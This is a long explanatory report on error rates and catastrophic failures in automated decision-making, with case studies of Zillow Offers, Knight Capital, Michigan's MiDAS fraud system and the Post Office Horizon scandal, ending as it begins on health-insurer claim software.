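# Automated decisions in place of human judgement at work: the evidence on error rates and catastrophic failure

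## Automated decisions, error rates and rare large losses

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make decisions that people would otherwise make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, how much to offer for a house, which job applicants to reject or when to restart a server. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, lists speed, consistency and easier growth among the benefits of ADM in *What is ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance. In the same chapter, the ICO warns of bias, opacity and errors that spread.

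For counting errors, a decision is automated if software makes it, or if a person adopts it from software without independent judgement. For example, a rejection counts as automated if a clerk clicks "reject" only because the screen is red.

### Kinds of system

The oldest kind of system runs on fixed rules and does not learn. An official or programmer writes a rule, such as "hold the payment if declared income and tax records differ by more than 10%", and the computer applies it to each case.

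Developers train a statistical model on thousands of past cases with known outcomes, which produces a rule the model uses to score new cases. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) mention fraud detection systems trained on transactions that people have already labelled.

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, which is enough to produce answers, documents and computer code. It also produces fabrications, which are false content presented as fact. An agent, a newer kind of system, is a language model with tools that let it run commands, send messages or place orders, so it can make mistakes in what it does as well as in what it writes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and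 their autonomy rose with it, while doubts about their reliability held back adoption.

Whether a system counts as "AI" is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines exclude software that only executes rules people wrote from the definition of AI, but include expert systems, which draw inferences from knowledge that human experts encoded. Losing benefit payments harms a claimant in the same way whichever kind of software made the decision. British data-protection law largely disregards the distinction too, and the ICO notes that automated decision-making need not involve AI or even a complex algorithm.

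### How far the software replaces a person

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, through the levels now familiar from self-driving cars, to a five-level scale for AI agents. Three levels are enough for most purposes: the software advises and a person decides, the software decides subject to a person's review, or the software acts alone.

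The middle degree causes the trouble because people can easily claim to review decisions, but reviewing them is hard. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) treats a decision in Britain as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Under the ICO's draft chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), meaningful involvement requires a reviewer to look at the decision before it takes effect, understand the system's limits, weigh the relevant facts and have the authority to change the result. Spot checks do not qualify because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Similarly, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) requires a reviewer who can interpret the output, considers it alongside other information and has the power to overrule it.

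Practice often falls short of this. When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, most employers said the tools only supported their decisions, but the ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were using them to make solely automated decisions. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but reads only the green applications and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A person therefore chooses the successful candidates, while software rejects the others in the same hiring round. Part of the explanation may be automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, and part is the volume of applications.

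AI agents raise the same difficulty. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, classifies agents by the user's role. At the fourth level, "approver", the agent asks for consent only when it fails or reaches a risky step. At the fifth, "observer", the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" at the approver level as an open problem. Most agents are still not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks.

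### Counting errors

An error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the total number of decisions of that kind, which is the denominator. A hundred wrong refusals would be an unacceptably high error rate among 200 decisions (50%) but an extremely low one among ten million (0.001%). A count of failures without a denominator therefore shows that failures can happen, but very little about how often they do.

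An error can also be either a false positive, where the system wrongly flags a case, or a false negative, where it misses a case it should have flagged. For example, an insurer might have 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and software that catches 95% of the frauds but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
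| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| All claims | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 950 out of 5,900, or about 16%, so about five out of six people the insurer flags have done nothing wrong.

Yet the vendor could truthfully call this software 95% accurate, since it gets 5,000 of 100,000 claims wrong. A program that flagged nobody would be useless, but it would be 99% accurate because it would get only the 1,000 fraudulent claims wrong.

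The low predictive value comes from the base rate, the share of fraud among all claims. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the honest claims is more than 95% of the fraudulent ones. If one claim in ten were fraudulent, the same software would produce 9,500 true flags and 4,500 false ones, a predictive value of 68%. To reach even 50% at the original base rate, the insurer would have to cut wrongful flags from 5% of honest claims to just under 1%.

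The same 4,950 false flags can be correctly reported as 5% of honest claims or as 84% of all flags. Someone who is accused needs the second figure. The table also assumes that somebody knows the truth about every claim. In practice, the 50 missed frauds go undetected unless an investigator samples the claims that the software passed, and many of the false flags come to light only when the accused person has the time and nerve to object.

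### When the rarer error costs more

An error rate counts all mistakes equally. Expected loss accounts for their severity by multiplying the chance of each kind of error by the loss it causes and adding up the results.

Suppose a person errs on 4% of decisions and each error costs $100, for an expected loss of $4 per decision. A machine makes these $100 errors on only 1% of decisions, for an expected loss of $1, but it also makes a $1 million mistake once in 100,000 decisions, which adds $10. The machine errs about a quarter as often as the person, but its expected loss per decision is nearly three times as large, at $11.

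A trial would probably miss the expensive mistake, because there is a 90% chance that it never occurs in 10,000 decisions. If it doesn't occur, the machine appears to cost $1 per decision and the trial looks successful. Rare errors that are very large or impossible to undo are catastrophic failures. They include ruinous losses, deaths, wrongful convictions and the destruction of data.

On these figures, effort is better spent limiting the largest losses than reducing ordinary errors. Halving the machine's ordinary error rate would save 50 cents per decision, while a hard limit that stopped any single mistake from costing more than $10,000 would save $9.90 without any improvement to the model.

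The example assumes, questionably, that the person never makes the million-dollar mistake. If the person had the same one-in-100,000 chance of making it, the order would reverse, with an expected loss of $14 for the person and $11 for the automated system. A fair comparison therefore needs the human baseline, which is the error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions, for both rare disasters and everyday mistakes.

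### What a clean record proves

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how long a system must run without a rare, expensive error before anybody can rely on it. After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

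The rule became known through medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged its use on fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting zero deaths from keyhole operations as conclusive evidence of safety. Small trials now cause a similar problem in robotics. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule to plan its tests. The researchers need a few hundred runs without damage in each condition to claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

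Showing that catastrophic failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 decisions takes about 300,000 decisions without one. In the example above, the machine matches the person's $4 only if it makes its million-dollar mistake no more than 3 times in a million decisions, and showing this would take a million decisions without that mistake.

A single failure during the test makes it longer still. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates software that learns by trial and error, certifying a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. With 95% confidence and a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure raises the requirement from about 300,000 decisions to about 474,000.

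The upper bound is also easy to misuse in the other direction, by treating the highest rate that the record has not ruled out as the most likely rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), a statistics article, warns that people who use such bounds in further decision calculations, in order to be cautious, may get bad results. For example, a thousand decisions without a failure give a bound of 0.3%. If a failure loses $1 million, using that bound as the failure rate gives an expected cost of $3,000 per decision, which would rule out nearly any new system or new employee. The article recommends using everything else known about the risk and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation.

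### One fault in every case, and cases that change

The rule of three depends on independent trials, and automated decisions are often nothing of the kind.

Claims clerks make different mistakes from one another, so if one in a hundred misreads a regulation, only about one case in a hundred is affected, and a colleague may notice that the results look odd. The same misreading in software affects every case the rule applies to, in the same way, from the first day. The ICO makes this point about out-of-date data, an error that "can scale quickly, affecting large numbers of people".

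Average error rates can hide how concentrated mistakes are. Clerks who err on 1% of 100,000 cases make about 1,000 mistakes. If a hundred software systems each handle 100,000 cases, and one has a fault that spoils every case while the other 99 work perfectly, the systems also average 1,000 mistakes each, but all the mistakes affect one system's customers at once. Uniform errors are easier to deal with once discovered, because a single correction fixes all later decisions and an investigator who finds one victim knows how to search for the rest, though this does little for people who have already lost a house.

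A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability when every case is processed identically. Ten thousand routine claims that pass through the same few lines of code are closer to one trial than to ten thousand, and they do not test the code that handles unusual claims. *Physical AI* raises a similar concern about robot trials, which may share an operator, a setup or one continuous session.

A model's results can also get worse without any change to the model, if the cases it handles come to differ from those its developers built it on. This is called distribution shift, and it can happen when fraudsters learn new tricks, prices change or a hospital starts admitting a different mix of patients. If fraud fell from 1% to 0.2% of the insurer's claims, and the software still caught the same share of frauds and flagged the same share of honest claims, it would produce 190 true flags and 4,990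 false ones. Its predictive value would drop from 16% to under 4%, and no test on last year's claims would have revealed the drop. *Physical AI* states that its own bounds do not establish that a system will cope with such shifts. Fixed rules have the same problem, since a threshold that made sense in one year can be badly wrong five years later.

### How good the evidence is

These calculations need real counts, which are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI as "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". The available evidence varies a lot in quality. For estimating how often automated decisions go wrong, it is reasonable to rank audits highest and surveys lowest, though a careful survey can be more reliable than a careless audit.

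An auditor with access to the records can re-examine decisions drawn from a known total, and so can report both the number of errors and the number of decisions they came from. Courts and public inquiries come next. They are the best source on what happened and why, because they can compel documents and question witnesses, but cases reach them because somebody complained, and they usually don't count the decisions that nobody contested. In controlled experiments, researchers fix the number of trials in advance and score every one, but the task may only loosely resemble the job.

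Company statements rank below these. A firm knows its own figures better than any outsider, but it chooses which to publish. Press reports reveal failures that firms want to keep quiet, though reporters look for striking cases and sometimes have only one side's account.

Surveys come last because they record what respondents believe about their own organisations, or are willing to admit. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely. But most of the employers the ICO examined had described automated decisions as human ones, whether sincerely or not. If Zinc's respondents did the same, the true share is higher than 37%, and the survey can't show by how much.

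## Buying houses and trading shares by algorithm: Zillow Offers and Knight Capital

A wrong price is easier to detect than a wrongly rejected job applicant, because it eventually shows up in someone's accounts. Zillow, an American property-listings company, lost $881 million before tax in 2021 in the division that bought and resold houses at prices its statistical models helped to set. Knight Capital, a stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on shares that its order-routing software, which followed fixed rules, traded by mistake in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

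### How Zillow priced a house

Zillow Offers, which opened in 2018, made cash offers to homeowners, repaired the houses it bought and resold them on the open market. Its prices started from the Zestimate, a statistical estimate of the current value of more than 100 million American homes. A pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how much its value would change by then. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022) gave this description when summarising a complaint by Zillow's investors. In February 2021, according to the complaint, Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the pricing expert. In June, it changed the Zestimate to make it react faster to market trends.

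On its earnings call of 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) told analysts that Zillow Offers had depended on forecasting house prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow aimed to keep returns within two percentage points of break-even because it wanted to earn fees rather than bet on house prices.

A margin of two percentage points leaves little room for error. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 today, repairs and other costs will come to $32,000, and the model predicts that prices will rise 8% before resale. The buyer can pay $400,000 and expect to break even by selling for $432,000. If prices rise only 2%, the house sells for $408,000 and the buyer loses $24,000, or 6% of the purchase price.

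By Zillow's own account, house prices rose faster than its models predicted in the first half of 2021, and it made 5.76% on the homes it sold in the second quarter. Encouraged by its early results, it decided to buy faster. Price growth then slowed sharply, leaving Zillow with houses it expected to sell at a loss.

The second-quarter profit was already well outside the two-point band. A large error that increases profit is easy to mistake for skill. In September, Zillow's chief operating officer acknowledged to investors that much of the gain came from rising prices, but said some of the improvement was "durable".

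Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told analysts in November that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). He didn't give that error rate as a percentage. He instead gave the average return per home, which combines forecasting errors with the costs of repairs, delays and selling.

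### The write-down and the closure

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow (2021) announced with that quarter's results that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about 25% of its staff, or roughly 1,600 people. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for, and it forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter.

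A write-down of this kind is itself a forecast of house prices, and Zillow's forecast was too low. In a shareholder letter the following February, Zillow (2022) reported fourth-quarter write-downs of only $93 million, because homes had resold for more than it expected. But it lost an average of $24,738 per home before interest, or 6.19% of revenue, on the 8,353 homes it sold that quarter.

Zillow said it closed Zillow Offers because house prices had proved much less predictable than it had assumed. In a fuller explanation, Barton said he thought Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets, but the business needed to grow many times larger to make steady profits, and at that scale a similar mistake might endanger the whole company. He also cited a backlog of repairs and a low acceptance rate of only about 10% among serious sellers who asked for an offer.

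### Why a model that is right on average can still lose money

The 10% figure matters because sellers choose which offers to accept. Owners usually know things about their houses that aren't in a model's data, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour, and they can compare an offer with what local agents suggest. They therefore tend to refuse offers that are too low and accept those that are too high, which economists call adverse selection.

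Suppose a company makes 3,000 offers for houses that are each worth $400,000 to it after costs. A third of the offers are $20,000 too low, a third are exactly right and a third are $20,000 too high, so the average error is zero.

| Offer | Offers made | Share accepted | Houses bought | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 too low | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | −$0.4 million |
| Correct | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | $0 |
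| $20,000 too high | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | $4.0 million |
| All offers | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | $3.6 million |

The company overpays by an average of $12,000 on the houses it buys. Testing the model on all 3,000 houses would not reveal the problem, because the average error across them is zero.

Lowering every offer by $20,000 would turn the loss into a small profit but cut purchases from 300 houses to 100, assuming nobody accepts an offer that is $40,000 too low and the other acceptance rates stay as in the table. If the company instead raised every offer by $20,000, and 40% of owners accepted an offer that was $40,000 too high, purchases would more than double to 680, but the total overpayment would rise more than fivefold, to $20 million.

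Errors over time don't cancel out either. When prices rise faster than a model predicts, the company's offers are too low and few owners accept. When growth slows, its offers are too high and many accept, so it buys the most houses when its forecasts are furthest above actual prices.

The amount Zillow lost to adverse selection is unknown. A low acceptance rate is consistent with substantial adverse selection, but many owners may have asked for an offer out of curiosity. Adverse selection can't explain the whole swing from profit to loss, since sellers were presumably just as choosy in the second quarter, when Zillow made money.

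### The model or the managers

Zillow's investors blame its managers in a complaint published by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2026). They allege that managers thought the model was pricing homes too low for the market and causing Zillow to miss its purchase targets. According to the complaint, the managers responded with "Project Ketchup", which tried to catch up with rival buyers by raising the prices that the algorithm and analysts had produced. These increases were called overlays.

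The 2022 court order puts the alleged increase at an average of 4% to 8% from late May or early June to August 2021. The same court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) describes increases of up to 7%, after which purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow attributed the growth to better pricing models and strong demand. The plaintiffs also allege that managers caused the repair backlog by cutting contractors' pay until many turned down work. Zillow had blamed shortages of labour and supplies.

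These are allegations, partly based on statements by unnamed former employees, and the judge had to assume they were true when deciding whether the case could proceed. A trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. Real Estate News (2026) reported in August that Zillow still hoped the Supreme Court would review the decision to let investors sue as a group. According to the appeal ruling attached to Zillow's petition (Zillow, 2026), the company argued that it did not reveal the manual overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021. This argument was about the timing of its disclosures, but it makes little sense unless the overlays existed.

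The overlays were also large enough to matter. Taking 4% to 8% off the purchase prices would change the fourth quarter's average loss of 6.19% to somewhere between a loss of about 2% and a gain of about 1%, close to Zillow's target band. The comparison is rough, since some of the homes sold that quarter may have had no overlay.

The two explanations overlap more than they appear to in the lawsuit. In both, the model priced houses too low in the spring and managers decided to buy faster, but they differ over what made the later offers too high. Both the overlays and the slowdown probably contributed. The overlays would have done less harm if prices had kept accelerating, and the slowdown would have done less harm if Zillow had paid less for the houses. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare the model's original price for each house with its resale price. If Zillow would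 have broken even at the original prices, then human decisions caused the losses.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The cause is much clearer at Knight, thanks to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets.

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had done this too, with a counter that stopped it once it had traded enough shares to fill the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer have stopped when an order was complete.

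In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

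The first warnings came at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and to an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending small orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that they were complete but could not pass this information to the router. Senior staff saw large holdings accumulating in an account for unmatched trades, but they couldn't quickly work out where the trades were coming from.

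Technicians tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, presumably because they suspected it was the cause. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

By the end, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

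### Faster than anybody could intervene

Knight's system was conventional software, and even the faulty server ran its code exactly as written. The mistake was simple, but it was dangerous because the system repeated it about 1,500 times a second. A clerk placing the same order over and over by telephone might have managed a few dozen before somebody intervened.

The account for unmatched trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff had to watch a screen that lagged when trading was heavy and didn't display the limit or raise an alarm. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second, so even an attentive employee with a perfect screen would have been too late to enforce the limit.

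Even a very loose automatic stop could have prevented most of the damage. At the same steady pace, a cut-off at $100 million, fifty times the official limit, would have halted trading after about 40 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, it would have lost about $7 million on $100 million of positions, instead of $460 million.

Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

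The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Such a check would have caught this mistake, but a hard limit on losses also protects against mistakes that nobody has thought of. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

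### Two losses without an error rate

The SEC traced the loss to a particular server and piece of code. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, but the sequence of events is detailed enough to leave little doubt about the cause. An error rate still can't be calculated from this account. The SEC's order does not include how many customer orders the router handled correctly that day or in earlier years, and the errors could be counted as one missed server, 212 customer orders or 4 million trades. A long clean record would not have helped either. The broken code sat on Knight's servers for seven years without causing a loss only because nobody was using it.

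Zillow's filings reliably show how much it lost and how many houses it sold, but they don't settle the cause. They also report averages rather than errors. An average loss of $24,738 could mean that nearly every house lost a little, or that a quarter of them lost about $100,000 each while the rest broke even. Calculating an error rate would require a definition of a wrong price, the result for each house, and the later sale prices of houses whose owners turned Zillow down. Without those sale prices, nobody can tell a bad model from a decent one whose offers sellers tended to accept when they were too high.

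## Fraud findings and claim denials: Michigan, the Post Office and US health insurers

Zillow and Knight lost their own money and recorded the losses in their accounts. When a benefits agency, a prosecutor or an insurer relies on a wrong output, the loss falls on somebody outside the organisation, who then has to prove the mistake. Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined its fraud findings and published the results. Court cases and a public inquiry exposed the British Post Office's errors. The best-known error rate for American health insurers comes from a lawsuit and is based on the few patients who appealed.

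### How a mismatch became fraud in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS ran on fixed rules. It was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

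According to the opinion, MiDAS compared what employers and claimants had reported and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records didn't match. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they dealt with the agency online, or 14 if they used paper. If no reply arrived in time, the rules treated the silence as deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from an honest error.

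MiDAS's own arithmetic produced some of the mismatches. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, as summarised in the same court's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), the system averaged a person's quarterly income over every week of the quarter. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter, truthfully reporting no income for them. The formula spreads her $6,500 over all 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $500 a week while claiming.

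The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended averaging for cases where the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. They had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. But they wanted an examiner to review the decisions MiDAS proposed, though an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. In practice, MiDAS could flag a claim, find fraud and start collection without anyone opening the file.

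Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency established more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The rise alone didn't prove that the findings were wrong, since a better detector would also have produced more cases, but it was a good reason to check a few hundred of them by hand.

### Unread notices and fourfold penalties

MiDAS posted many of its questionnaires and notices to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. According to the complaint, it searched claims from the previous six years, which made unused accounts especially likely. The agency's new questionnaire did not warn claimants that not replying would lead to a fraud finding, although the consultants had advised making the consequences clearer. The notices that followed explained why the agency thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought the person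 had lied. The state's Auditor General also criticised these explanations, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded repayment with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If they didn't pay, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

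The agency demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She had not answered the questionnaire, and she admitted deleting some of the agency's e-mails and leaving letters in her online account unread, because she was no longer claiming benefits. Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency wrote to her old address. A witness for the agency said an examiner had made the findings against her, but the system's log recorded automatic changes made within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Mendyk acknowledged misreporting her wages and said it was a mistake.

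Even people who objected on time could still have money seized. Grant Bauserman, whose case is described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), was told in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested within the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It did not accept that he had been entitled to his benefits until September 2015, when it returned his money.

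### What the 93% figure counts

In December 2016, the agency said it had overturned 93% of the 22,427 fraud cases in a review, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported the exact number as 20,965. The 93% figure also appears in the federal court record, but the judge was repeating the plaintiffs' complaint, which attributed the finding to the Auditor General.

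That review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 fraud cases that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) attributed to the system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later examined the rest and published a larger, less quoted final count in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Reversed | Share reversed |
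|---|---|---|---|
| First review, computer only (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Final review, computer only (2017) | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Final review, computer then investigator (2017) | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Final review, all findings (2017) | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

The better figure for fully automated findings is therefore 85%. If the final count includes all the cases in the first review, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the remaining fully automated findings, a smaller share than in the first review.

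The percentages in each row are shares of fraud findings, not of unemployment claims. The 85% means that when MiDAS worked alone, about 15% of its fraud findings were correct. This figure doesn't measure the share of all claims that the system handled wrongly, and the review did not look for fraud that MiDAS had missed.

Some people still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. In most reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In others, the reviewers lacked proof. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. The use of averaged wages as evidence was the reason for 72% of them. The U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed this practice,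 so reviewers dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get. Some of the people cleared may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove.

On the other hand, the agency was reviewing its own decisions, and an outside reviewer might have reversed more of them. Neither possibility justifies the original findings, because the agency had penalised people for dishonesty without evidence of it.

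The 44% error rate in cases referred to investigators is a poor human baseline, because the agency did not choose those cases at random and its staff could apply the same rules as the computer, including the rule that silence meant fraud. The drop from 85% to 44% in the table therefore doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate. A better baseline would be the reversal rate for fraud findings from before 2013, reviewed to the same standard, but the agency's final count starts in October 2013.

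### Refunds and a settlement

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and made the change binding in a federal settlement, which it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Money from the system went into a state fund for penalties and interest, which grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Legislators had taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. After the final review, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

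In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state settled that October for a further $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

About 3,200 people shared the settlement, Bridge Michigan reported, which is roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency attributes about 40,000 wrongful accusations to computer errors. Most of the people accused did not qualify, because the settlement covered only those who had paid or lost a tax refund without a chance to defend themselves.

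The plaintiffs who sued individual officials in federal court did less well. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune because the four remaining plaintiffs had received some notice and a right of appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly established that this was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notice and right of appeal were adequate.

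### The Post Office and the Horizon accounts

The British Post Office's Horizon system, supplied by Fujitsu, was accounting software, not AI. It calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the subpostmaster who ran it seemed to have lost or stolen the difference. Post Office staff then decided whether to demand the money, end the subpostmaster's contract or prosecute.

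Horizon was also the main evidence that any money was missing. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster therefore had to show a fault in Horizon, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held its records and error reports. In 2019, after more than 500 subpostmasters had sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

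Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that the public inquiry found about 1,000 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 236 went to prison and that only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted were not convicted.

About 95% of Post Office prosecutions succeeded, so Horizon would have looked accurate to anyone who judged it by the conviction rate. But a court can correct a computer's mistake only if it has other evidence to check against, and many of these cases had little. Some defendants also pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison.

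The thousand convictions aren't enough to calculate Horizon's error rate, because they don't show how often its figures were right. Even if Horizon was nearly always right, many of the shortfalls investigators examined could have been false, since theft may be as rare as software error.

The number of convictions is also not an audited count of innocent people. In 2024, Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, using conditions such as the dates and the type of offence. Judges had been hearing appeals one at a time, which was slow, and many victims were old or didn't want to face another court. Ministers accepted that the Act might clear a few people who did steal, so that the rest could be cleared quickly.

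The evidence on harm is much stronger than the evidence on frequency. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, heard from many of the victims and published his findings on them first, in July 2025. He concluded there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. At least 59 had contemplated suicide, and 10 of them had attempted it. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* also lists divorce, alcohol addiction and serious mental illness among the consequences. About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation, ten times the number convicted. Many never went to court but had covered shortfalls with their own money or lost their branches. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that some had to repay only small sums.

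The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* explains that Sir Wyn left the allocation of blame to a later volume. But he had already concluded that senior employees knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Automation bias can't fully explain this, because some of these people had reason to doubt the output and went on using it in court.

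Police are investigating 53 people and have interviewed 13 of them under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The police hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but say this could take up to five years longer without more staff.

### nH Predict, PxDx and the insurers' reply

Patients have accused American health insurers of letting software refuse claims while doctors or other staff merely sign the refusals. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a statistical model from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The model uses records of earlier patients to estimate how long somebody will need care, such as a nursing home stay, after leaving hospital.

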